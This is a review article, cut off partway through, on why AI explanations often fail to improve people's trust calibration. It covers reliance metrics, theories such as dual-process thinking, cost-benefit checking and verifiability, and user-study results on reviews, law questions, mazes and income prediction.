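# Why AI explanations often fail to improve trust calibration: effort, selective reading and the evidence from user studies

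## What trust calibration means and what explanations were meant to do for it

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an AI system and how reliable that system is, ideally case by case. It matters wherever an AI gives advice and a person makes the final decision, as when a doctor considers a suggested diagnosis or a judge considers a defendant's estimated risk of reoffending. The AI will sometimes be wrong, so the person needs a way to tell which recommendations to follow. Explanations seemed like an obvious way to help because they show some of the basis for each recommendation. In many experiments they have not helped, and people who see them still accept many wrong recommendations and reject many right ones.

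A book review shows how this can happen. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) to decide whether reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative, with an AI's recommendation beside the text. The book review opened with praise and ended with criticism. The AI wrongly classed it as positive, with 62.7% confidence, and highlighted the most positive sentence, which came first, as its explanation. A reader who stops at the highlight sees praise and accepts the recommendation as reasonable. One version of the screen also highlighted the most negative sentence, and the experimenters remarked that people could easily miss the ending without it. Across the study, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

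### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Engineers and psychologists worried about misplaced trust in machines long before anyone built explanations for AI. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) reviews decades of this work and describes cases of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

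Lee and See define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose if it fails. Reliance is the behaviour of following the advice. More trust usually means more reliance, but not always. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still looks like the best option. A trust questionnaire therefore may not predict what people will do, and experimenters usually also count how often people accept the advice.

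Lee and See describe three ways in which trust can fail to match what a machine can do. The overall level can be too high or too low. Trust can have poor resolution, which means that large differences in the machine's capability produce only small differences in trust. It can also lack specificity, as when a person trusts the whole machine equally although some of its functions work better than others. Getting the overall level right does not ensure good decisions. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, imagine an AI that is right in 70% of two-option decisions and a person who accepts 70% of its recommendations. If the person cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and so accepts 70% of each kind, only 58% of the final decisions will be correct (49% from accepting right recommendations and 9% from rejecting wrong ones), compared with 70%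 if the person had accepted every recommendation.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, separate calibrating trust from raising it. People accept more of a system's advice when they learn that it is highly accurate, but this may not help them pick out the bad advice. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if an AI's errors follow no pattern, nobody can spot them, and the best policy is to accept everything from an AI that is more accurate than oneself and nothing from one that is less accurate. Judging each case helps only when some of the errors are recognisable.

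Each decision falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the AI was right and whether the person accepted its answer.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) sort decisions this way in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, and the underreliance rate is the share of right ones that they reject. The discrimination gap is the acceptance rate for right recommendations minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. Someone who accepts at random, however often, has an expected gap of zero, and a perfect judge has a gap of 100 points. Researchers still dispute how to measure appropriate reliance, and *From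 Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found three competing views in 22 experiments. The table is still the simplest starting point.

Error recovery means rejecting the AI's wrong answer and choosing the correct one. With two options, rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one, but with four, a person still has to find the correct answer among the remaining three, so recovering from an error is harder than suspecting one.

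All these rates require decisions that have a known correct answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, describe trust calibration as the dominant framing of AI-assisted decision making and object that researchers have also applied it to decisions that have no such answer. Their example is a hiker who follows an AI's recommendation to take the left path because it is shorter. The path is shorter, but it has no trees, and when a storm breaks, the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. Knowing that the recommendation was correct does not settle whether following it was a good decision. The objection is fair, and it limits how far laboratory results apply to messier choices. It matters less in the laboratory, where experimenters can pick tasks with clear answers. Bansal and colleagues kept only unambiguous reviews for this reason.

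### How accuracy can rise while calibration gets worse

In an invented example, an AI advises on 100 cases with two options each and is right in 80 of them. One group of people sees only the AI's answers, and a second group sees the same answers with explanations.

| Invented numbers | Without explanations | With explanations | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, of 80 | 64 | 72 | 80 |
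| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 20 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| Correct final decisions, of 100 | 74 | 76 | 80 |
| Underreliance | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Overreliance | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Discrimination gap | 30 points | 10 points | 0 points |

The first group gets 64 cases right by accepting and 10 by rejecting, for a total of 74. The second group gets 72 and 4, for a total of 76. Overreliance has risen from 50% to 80% and the discrimination gap has shrunk from 30 points to 10, but an experimenter who looked only at accuracy would record a small success. The second group accepted more recommendations of both kinds, gaining 8 correct decisions on the right ones and losing 6 on the wrong ones. Because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by four to one, overreliance can rise by almost four percentage points for every point that underreliance falls, and accuracy will still go up.

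Both groups would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Rejecting a recommendation helps only when it is wrong, so rejections improve the overall result only if more than half of the rejected recommendations are wrong. In the first group 10 of the 26 rejected recommendations were wrong, and in the second 4 of 12. As acceptance approaches 100%, joint accuracy approaches the AI's own accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes this limit in general terms.

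A little algebra shows what the discrimination gap measures. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the acceptance rate for right recommendations and *w* the acceptance rate for wrong ones. With two options, the share of correct final decisions is

*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*).

Schoeffer and colleagues prove that a person who cannot tell right from wrong recommendations, and accepts a share *A* of all of them, can expect

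*pA* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*),

which rises steadily with *A* as long as the AI does better than a coin toss. Now compare a real person with a blind one who accepts equally often. The difference between the two expressions comes to 2*p*(1 − *p*)(*r* − *w*), a constant times the discrimination gap. In the invented example, blind acceptance at the first group's rate would give 64.4 correct decisions on average, and at the second group's rate 72.8. So people's own judgement added 9.6 correct decisions without explanations and only 3.2 with them.

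Real experiments can have the same structure. Lai and Tan asked people to detect deceptive hotel reviews. The AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. Zhang and colleagues observe that with such a large gap, anything that makes people accept more advice will tend to improve their accuracy. They also note that explanations and other aids in that study made people more likely to accept both right and wrong recommendations. Bansal and colleagues list the assisted accuracy as 74.6%, far above people alone and about 12 points below the AI alone.

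The goal is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Schoeffer and colleagues show that the range of acceptance rates that makes this possible shrinks as the AI improves. When the AI is right 90% of the time, a person must accept more than 80% of its recommendations to have any chance of beating it. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. On the reviews, it was right 84% of the time, and unaided workers in the pilot studies scored 85% to 87%. When accuracy is this similar, neither blind acceptance nor blind rejection is a good strategy, and an explanation that helps people judge the AI's recommendations can produce a measurable improvement.

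### The explanations, and the hope behind them

Most of the explanations in these experiments concern one recommendation at a time. The most common are feature-based explanations, which show the parts of the input that counted most towards the AI's answer. For a text, this usually means highlighted words. For a table of facts about a person, such as age, occupation and hours worked, it may mean bars whose lengths show each fact's influence. For an image, it means a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the regions that mattered most. Bansal and colleagues generated their AI highlights with LIME, a program that deletes words from a text, records how the AI's output changes and estimates each word's weight from those changes.

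Example-based explanations show other cases, often from the AI's training data, that resemble the case at hand or influenced the answer. Narrative explanations give a rationale in ordinary prose. Language models now usually write them, but in 2021 Bansal and colleagues found no automatic method that produced reasonable ones for law school admission questions, so they wrote their own with the help of a preparation book. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 11 used feature-based explanations and 6 used example-based ones.

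Experimenters often compare all of these with a plainer alternative, a confidence score, which is the AI's estimated probability that its answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues expressed theirs as the number of times out of 10 that the model's prediction is correct for similar people. In theory, decision-makers can follow the AI when the score is high and think for themselves when it is low, provided the scores are accurate. Zhang and colleagues checked that their scores matched the actual outcomes, while Bansal and colleagues found that their review classifier produced poor scores and corrected them using a separate set of reviews.

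Explanations were supposed to work less directly. The person would read the explanation for each recommendation, notice when the reasoning looked wrong, and reject the answer. Bansal and colleagues describe the hope that people will know to be sceptical when an explanation does not "make sense", and Vasconcelos and colleagues report the same intuition, that an incorrect explanation will prompt closer scrutiny. Zhang and colleagues describe a version for feature-based explanations. When the AI is unsure, perhaps no single feature stands out, so the display looks inconclusive and puts the person on guard. This reasoning had helped to motivate the technique, but in 2020 Zhang and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested it in AI-assisted decisions.

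In the book review, the chain already breaks in the middle, because the highlighted sentence really was positive. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) goes further and calls the idea that explanations can calibrate trust one of its field's false assumptions. That seems too strong as a general claim, because Vasconcelos and colleagues did reduce overreliance with explanations in difficult mazes, where the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check.

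### What the experiments compare

To find out what an explanation adds, an experimenter needs a comparison group that sees the AI's answer without one, known as the prediction-only condition. Comparing against people who work unaided isn't enough, because any improvement might come from the answer itself. Some experimenters also show the comparison group a confidence score, as Bansal and colleagues did to make the baseline stronger. An explanation might help people who would otherwise see only the answer, but add nothing for those who already see a confidence score.

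Experiments also differ in when participants see the AI's advice. In a one-step workflow, they see the case and the AI's recommendation together and decide once. In a two-step workflow, they answer alone, then see the recommendation and may revise their answer. The two-step design comes from research on how people take advice from other people, and it is now the dominant one. Raees and Papangelis found a procedure with two or more steps in 20 of their 22 experiments and a one-step procedure in only 4. Some experiments used both.

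Recording a person's answer before they see the AI's advice helps researchers distinguish persuasion from coincidental agreement. In a one-step experiment, which lacks this first answer, they can't tell whether the AI misled someone who accepted a wrong recommendation or whether that person would have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer and colleagues think this difference matters ethically as well as statistically, and their measure counts only cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice disagree. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, similarly define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation given that it differs from their own.

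Schoeffer and colleagues still focus on the one-step workflow. They note that in many real decisions people don't answer independently before seeing the AI's answer, and that people who commit to a first answer may cling to it. Answering first also makes people think about the case before they see any advice, which may by itself reduce overreliance. Overreliance rates from one-step and two-step experiments are therefore not directly comparable, even if the task, AI and explanation are identical.

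## Theories of why people do not use explanations to catch errors

An explanation helps a person catch an error only if they read it, find something in it that separates a right answer from a wrong one, and act on it. Researchers disagree about which of these steps usually fails. There are five theories, and they suggest different remedies. For example, if people aren't reading the explanations, designers should get them to read, but that would only waste people's time if the explanations contain nothing useful.

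Acceptance rates alone cannot show which theory is right. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), simulated users can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and verify its answer. But in most real experiments, a person who accepts a wrong answer unchecked looks the same as a person who checks it and misses the error. To tell the theories apart, an experimenter has to change something, such as the reward or the order of events, and see whether overreliance changes.

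### A general rule about the AI

Dual-process theory divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind (System 1) and a slow, deliberate kind (System 2). Fast thinking relies on heuristics, shortcuts that usually work but sometimes lead to predictable mistakes. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) use this theory to argue that people tend to avoid the effort of analysing every explanation. Instead, people form a general view of how competent the AI is and rely on that view from case to case. Someone who accepts recommendations because the AI is usually right will also accept the wrong ones.

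Buçinca and colleagues do not think shortcuts are always bad, since experts also depend on fast pattern recognition. But experts make mistakes this way too. In medicine, many diagnostic errors come from bias or putting information together badly rather than from missing knowledge. Checklists and pauses at the moment of decision have improved diagnosis more than teaching clinicians about bias in advance.

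This account differs from the others in predicting that overreliance should fall when something makes people think at the moment of decision, even if the explanation and the pay stay the same. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with cognitive forcing, for instance by asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. The account also implies that people who score high on need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, should catch more errors.

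The theory does not explain when people switch to slow thinking without being prompted, though they sometimes do. Vasconcelos and colleagues observe that people rarely send a suggested auto-reply to an important email from their boss, and that they overrule a virtual assistant that has misunderstood them.

### Checking when it pays

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice, not an unavoidable feature of human thinking. Borrowing from behavioural economics, they suppose that people weigh the drawbacks and benefits of different strategies, mostly without being aware of it. A person can engage with the task, by solving it alone or verifying the AI's answer, or simply rely on the AI. Engaging takes time and mental effort but makes the person more likely to be right, which may bring money, professional credit or satisfaction.

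On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes the AI's answer easier to check, and many explanations in earlier experiments did not. Reading a written argument about a law school admission question takes about as much effort as reading the question's passage. Judging whether a review is positive may already be so easy that an explanation can't make it easier.

A simple rule illustrates the idea. It is a simplification for this purpose and not a published model. Check the AI's answer if

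error rate × share of errors caught × value of a correct answer > cost of checking.

Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking catches 60% of its errors, and a correct answer earns 50 cents. Checking is then worth 0.10 × 0.60 × 50 = 3 cents per case. If checking takes 20 seconds and the person's time is worth $12 an hour, it costs 6.7 cents, so skipping it is rational. If a correct answer earns $2 instead, checking is worth 12 cents, which is more than it costs.

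| Invented case, with 10% errors | Checking is worth | Checking costs | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents per answer, 60% of errors caught, 20 seconds | 3 cents | 6.7 cents | No |
| $2 per answer, 60% caught, 20 seconds | 12 cents | 6.7 cents | Yes |
| 50 cents per answer, 60% caught, 5 seconds | 3 cents | 1.7 cents | Yes |
| $2 per answer, 10% caught, 20 seconds | 2 cents | 6.7 cents | No |

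In the third row, a good explanation cuts checking time to five seconds, so checking is worthwhile even at the low rate. In the last row, the explanation helps so little in spotting errors that reading it isn't worthwhile even for the higher reward. The rule overstates the value of checking, because it assumes that everyone who catches an error then finds the correct answer, and that checking never leads anyone to reject a correct answer.

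If this account is right, people will overrely on AI less when they earn more for accurate answers and when explanations are easier to check. Explanations should also help most on tasks that are hard to do alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues found this pattern in most of their maze experiments.

Because nobody observes mental effort directly, a framework like this could fit almost any result if researchers decided afterwards how much effort each option took. Vasconcelos and colleagues also apply it to cognitive forcing, suggesting in one passage that forcing makes the task harder and in another that it makes relying on the AI take more effort. Either explanation may be true, but the predictions about money and task difficulty test the framework better because the experimenters registered them in advance.

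### The explanation as a sign of competence

People may also take the mere presence of an explanation as evidence that the AI is competent. Buçinca and colleagues mention this possibility alongside their own account. Fluent or technical-looking explanations could plausibly have the same effect.

The cleanest test of whether the mere presence of an explanation persuades people uses a placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but no content. An invented example is "The system chose this answer because its analysis identified it as the best option." If presence alone persuades people, an empty explanation should raise acceptance about as much as a real one, whether the answer is right or wrong.

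The results conflict. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises several such experiments. In one, empty and real explanations raised trust equally in a system that recommended healthy choices. In another, empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. In a third, they raised trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human. In earlier work on chess puzzles by the same researchers, people did better on tests after explanations they could act on than after empty ones, so content evidently mattered there.

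*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) is harder to reconcile with the competence account. It tested classifiers that were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time, and explanations did not raise self-reported trust in any of them. Adding explanations lowered trust in the best classifier. For the middle one, explanations that reflected how the classifier worked did little harm to trust, while nonsensical ones lowered it. Participants distrusted the worst classifier regardless of the explanation.

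Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that tedious explanations, in this case written directions through a maze ("left, up, right"), did not increase trust. People overrelied on the AI about as much as when they saw only its answer. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experimenters had deliberately removed cues that might raise trust, for instance by calling the AI's answers "suggestions", and because a list of directions is not much like a confidently written paragraph.

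Language models produce confident paragraphs. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that a model's rationale for its own output does not describe how the model produced it, and that a bold rationale for an invented statement can give people false confidence. The paper does not test this experimentally, but its argument fits earlier findings, cited in *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), that plausible advice led people to trust incorrect information, especially when they knew little about the subject.

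*Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) cites 1978 research by the psychologists Langer, Blank and Chanowitz on the reasons people give one another. Raising the stakes eliminated the effect of uninformative reasons but not of informative ones. If the same holds for AI, explanations serve as a sign of competence mainly for people who have little reason to look closely, and this effect should shrink as the reward for accuracy grows.

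### Anchoring and confirmation

People can also think hard about a recommendation and still be misled by it. Anchoring is the tendency to be drawn towards the first answer one sees. Someone who has already seen the AI's answer may look for signs that it fits the case instead of working out the answer themselves. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation after deciding for themselves. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, note that an explanation can also act as an anchor if people see it before forming a view.

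People should therefore overrely less on the same AI answer and explanation if they commit to their own answer before seeing them. But dual-process theory predicts the same benefit, because committing to an answer also makes people think. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same time with the case and vary only whether they can see the AI's answer during that time.

The confirmation bias theory holds that people accept explanations that fit what they already believe and look for faults in those that don't. Fok and Weld add that people may find it easier to explain away a conflict than to resolve it. If this theory is right, people would read explanations closely when the AI contradicts them and hardly at all when it agrees. They would then probably miss mistakes they share with the AI, as a hasty reader of the book review would. Schemmer and colleagues' measure leaves out these shared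 mistakes because it counts only disagreements.

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) measured how much a fitting explanation adds. Participants saw a person's age and education, an AI's prediction of whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, and a highlight on the feature that supposedly mattered more. The experimenters used an artificial AI and artificial explanations, which let them change one thing at a time. The key comparison used 70 people who believed income rises with both age and education, and that education matters more.

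These 70 people agreed with 90.7% of predictions when the prediction matched their beliefs and the highlight was on education. Agreement fell to 83.6% when the experimenters moved the highlight to age and kept the prediction the same, and to 22.1% when they kept the highlight on education and reversed the prediction. The explanation therefore had a small effect of its own, in the direction that confirmation bias would suggest, but people mostly judged the AI's answer by what they already thought about the case.

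### Explanations that cannot be checked

Fok and Weld attribute the problem to the explanations themselves, whereas the accounts so far attribute it to how people treat them. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify whether the AI's answer is correct. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, and even a careful reader can't tell from that whether the answer is right.

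A maze is an exception, because if the AI draws its route to the exit, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems, a class of problems in computer science for which finding a solution probably takes exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick. One example is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a network of points so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring may take a very long time, but checking one only requires going through the links once.

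Feature-based explanations rarely work like this. The AI may give a credible reason for a wrong answer, as with the book review. It may also give a bad reason for a correct answer, and a person who notices may then reject that answer. Even if they avoid that mistake, they still have to solve the case from scratch, so the explanation saves them no time.

Explanations of the same type can differ in how much they help people check an AI's answer. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm is enough to confirm where Albert Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review doesn't show whether the AI has judged the review correctly. Fok and Weld also imagine asking which of a maze's three exits is nearest. They conjecture that drawing the route to one exit would barely help, while drawing the shortest route to each of the three would make the answer obvious.

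Even a poor AI can be useful if people can check its answers. In another of their examples, an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories is right only 10% of the time, but people can always tell when it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time without the AI would reach 82% by accepting its correct answers and ignoring the rest, and someone who is right half the time would reach 55%.

To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from published experiments. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Another 21 results showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but people did as well when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, after the results were public. A more convincing test would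 be to rate how checkable a set of explanations is before running the experiment.

Their argument also means that an explanation can help with a single decision without being faithful to what the AI computed, as long as it gives the person something to check. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* similarly recommends that, for whole systems, experts test an AI's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes instead of relying on explanations produced afterwards.

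### What the reader has to bring

Chen and colleagues prove a related result. An explanation derived from the model alone can help a person predict what the model will answer. Once they have seen the answer, however, the explanation cannot help them tell whether that answer is wrong unless they have some knowledge of the task.

Their example is an alien who has to sort texts by topic but understands no human language. From a highlight on the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this string of symbols with the sports category, but not whether the link makes sense. A human reader can judge whether the model used relevant information and whether it used that information sensibly. Most people would say a model used education in the wrong way if it predicted that a defendant was more likely to reoffend because they were well educated.

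Such judgements can also be mistaken. One model for detecting fake hotel reviews treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of deception, because the fake reviews in its data were about Chicago hotels and people who invent a stay tend not to mention particular streets or neighbourhoods. Someone who dismissed the model's answers because this clue looked absurd would have rejected good advice. Chen and colleagues suggest telling people how often the model is right when it relies on a given clue, which an ordinary highlight doesn't show.

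Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when people have no relevant knowledge. For 106 participants, they replaced "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B". These participants agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% among the 136 who saw the real names. But hiding the names stopped people from judging the case itself, not only the explanation. The result therefore shows that people defer when they know little, but it doesn't isolate what knowledge adds when people read an explanation. Chen and colleagues say that the experiment does not directly validate their theorems.

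Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation computed from the case and the AI's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. Anyone who offers people such an explanation is therefore assuming that they fall short of this ideal, which they do. For example, a route drawn through a maze contains nothing that a perfect solver could not work out from the maze, but it saves an ordinary person a long search. Such an explanation is valuable because it helps people extract information that they could not easily get for themselves, so how checkable it is depends largely on effort.

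The verifiability account makes the distinct prediction that if an explanation reveals nothing about whether the answer is right, higher pay, more time and closer reading will not help people use it to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

### Is skipping a bias or a sensible use of time?

Fok and Weld separate two standards for judging reliance. Under an outcome-graded standard, accepting a wrong answer is always a mistake. Under a strategy-graded standard, accepting an answer is appropriate whenever the AI could be expected to do better than the person. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and defers to the AI when it is wrong, that is overreliance by the first standard but good judgement by the second.

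The second standard is fairer to the person, and Fok and Weld prefer it. Experimenters still need the first to find out whether an explanation helps people catch errors. But a high overreliance rate does not by itself show that people are reasoning badly. In many online experiments, participants earn almost nothing for accuracy, so they have little reason to check carefully. Buçinca and colleagues, for example, paid a flat $2.50, plus a $3 bonus for the top performer in each batch. It would be better evidence of a bias if people still skipped checking when it was clearly worth the effort.

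A worker may have good reason not to check an AI's output, even when this harms the employer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose how much to delegate to an AI and how hard to check its output. In its main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Some workers who are bad at spotting errors still delegate the task and check nothing, because the effort they save outweighs the extra failures for them. The employer loses more from each failure and would prefer that these workers did the task themselves. This happens even though nobody in the model is biased or misinformed. Small differences in workers' ability to spot errors can also lead to a sudden change from careful checking to none.

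All this assumes that people know how often the AI is wrong. In the invented example at $2 per answer, checking is worthwhile if the error rate is above about 5.6%. Someone who believes the AI errs 5% of the time will skip the check, and if the true rate is 10%, they lose about 5 cents per case. Huang and colleagues find that workers who overestimate the AI delegate more, leaving the employer worse off in a wider range of cases. Underestimating the AI prevents some of this harm but also loses some of the benefit.

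*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows that underestimating an AI's error rate can do more harm than overestimating it. In Lijo's model, it takes five minutes on average to find an error in an AI's draft, ten minutes to fix it, and ten hours to deal with it if nobody catches it. Checking therefore saves time overall once more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. If the true rate is well above that, a worker who believes it is ten times lower saves about 12 minutes of work on each task but loses 33.5 minutes overall when the time spent on uncaught errors is included. A worker who believes it is ten times higher loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo tested the effect of underestimation on AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and missed an error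 in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate.

People also have trouble correcting a wrong belief about the error rate, because they learn about errors mainly by checking. In Lijo's example, someone would have to check 352 drafts carefully and find no errors to be 95% confident that checking is unnecessary. A person who stops checking for good reasons can therefore miss that those reasons no longer hold.

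### Which accounts can hold together

Most of these theories can be true at the same time. A sensible person may adopt a general rule such as "follow the AI" when checking each case is not worth the effort, so dual-process theory and the cost-benefit account may describe the same behaviour at different levels. They make different predictions when the reward changes from case to case. People who weigh effort against reward should check the valuable cases more, whereas a fixed rule should lead people to treat every case alike.

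The competence account is compatible with the cost-benefit account. If an impressive explanation makes the AI seem more reliable, people expect fewer errors, and checking seems less worthwhile. This would explain how explanations can increase overreliance even among people who use their time sensibly. In the simplest version of the cost-benefit account, an explanation that doesn't change the effort of checking should not change how often people accept recommendations. Yet Bansal and colleagues found that explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong recommendations. Something besides the effort of checking must have contributed, and it is plausible that people took the explanations as a sign of competence.

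Uncheckable explanations fit this account too, because checking them catches almost no errors and people are right to ignore them. The sharpest practical disagreement is over whether making people think more will help. Dual-process theory suggests that it will. If Fok and Weld are right, it will help only when people can find the error in the case itself or when the explanation gives them something to check. Anchoring and confirmation are the hardest to combine with the other theories because they concern the direction of people's thinking rather than the amount. A person who thinks longer may only find more reasons to agree.

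| Account | What the experimenter changes | Expected result if the account is right |
|---|---|---|
| General rule about the AI | Makes people think at the moment of decision, with the same pay and explanation | Overreliance falls |
| Cost-benefit choice | Raises the reward for accuracy or makes checking easier | Overreliance falls |
| Sign of competence | Replaces the explanation with an empty one that looks similar | Acceptance stays as high as with the real explanation |
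| Anchoring and confirmation | Shows the AI's answer later, with equal time to think; or varies whether the AI agrees with the person | Overreliance falls when the answer comes later; people read more closely when the AI disagrees |
| Uncheckable explanations | Gets people to read the explanation more carefully | The discrimination gap grows only if the explanation lets people check the answer |

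## Experiments that add feature-based explanations to an AI prediction

An AI's answer can change people's decisions substantially even without an explanation, so experiments need a prediction-only condition. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to solve visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. People answered each puzzle alone, then could revise after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation (a heatmap for some puzzles, a written rationale for others). They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. If the study had not measured accuracy before the explanation was shown, the explanation would seem to have raised accuracy by almost 12 points.

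The explanations did make people more confident. On a five-point scale, average confidence was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the AI's answer and 3.81 after the explanation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), which covers 3,735 interactions between people and an AI, also reports that explanations raised confidence without improving analysts' performance.

The AI and the people should also be about equally accurate. Bansal and colleagues list eight earlier studies in which explanations appeared to help, and report that the AI would have done better alone in all of them. On a nutrition task, for instance, people scored 46% alone and 74% with the AI, while the AI scored 75% alone. When the AI is that much more accurate, people can improve their scores just by following its advice, as with the deceptive hotel reviews. They may also have few errors to catch, since a much more accurate AI may fail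 mainly on cases that people get wrong too.

### Reviews, law school questions and the confidence score

Bansal and colleagues designed three tasks to meet these conditions. Crowd workers judged 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews, or answered 20 law school admission questions with four options each. The AI was about as accurate as people on all three tasks. On the law school questions, it scored 65%, and people in a pilot study scored 67%. The experimenters recruited 1,626 workers and ended up with about 100 in each group.

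One group worked without the AI. All the others saw the AI's answer and its confidence score, and the baseline group saw only these. On the reviews, four more groups also saw explanations. The first saw highlighted words that supported the AI's answer, and the second saw highlights for both possible answers. The third saw highlights for both answers when the AI's confidence was below its median, and only the supporting ones otherwise. The fourth followed the same rule, but with phrases that one of the experimenters had picked by hand. For the law school questions, all the explanations were short written arguments.

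The pay gave participants a reason to look for the AI's errors. They earned five cents for each correct answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents if they scored above 90% or a dollar if they scored above 95%. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, so copying it would not earn a bonus. Participants also learned after each review whether their answer was correct.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, which was also better than the AI alone. Adding highlights that supported the AI's answer gave a score of 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the other two tasks, people with the AI also did better than people or the AI alone, and again no explanation significantly improved on the confidence score. The hand-picked phrases did not significantly improve scores either, although people liked them. On the beer reviews, 70% of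 the people who saw these phrases rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% in the baseline group.

The average was flat, but on the beer reviews and the law school questions, supporting explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Because the beer reviews had only two options, this means that people accepted the AI's answer more often there, whether it was right or wrong. As in the invented example of 100 cases, the AI's right answers far outnumbered its wrong ones (42 to 8), so a small gain in accuracy when it was right could offset a larger loss when it was wrong.

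The book reviews were an exception, with supporting highlights improving accuracy by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on this task were ones people rarely made unaided, so participants may have stopped deferring to it after seeing a few obvious errors. When describing how they worked, 30% of participants who worked on book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered law school questions. This explanation came after the results, but it fits the idea that people catch errors when they can find them in the case itself.

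The confidence score alone was also hard to improve on. In both sets of reviews, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 cases where its confidence was above the median and on 18 of the 25 below it. Anyone who followed the AI when it was confident and read carefully otherwise already had most of the information needed to avoid its errors. Highlights for both answers made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but overall accuracy did not rise significantly.

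Everyone in the baseline group saw a confidence score, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would beat a bare answer. A second experiment by Cohen and colleagues compared heatmaps with a bare answer, using ten puzzles on which the AI was right six times. Unaided people solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and the four groups with AI help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Accuracy, acceptance of right answers and error recovery did not differ significantly among these four groups. But with only 20 people in each group and four wrong AI answers per person, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the heatmap group saw answers from one model, while the prediction-only group saw a mixture from two.

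### Confidence scores and bars for each feature

Zhang and colleagues had already compared confidence scores and explanations by asking people to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, each with a note on how many out of ten people with that characteristic earned that much. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more, giving their own answer before they saw the AI's. The experimenters deliberately included many cases on which the AI was unsure, which lowered its accuracy to 75%, compared with 65% for people working alone.

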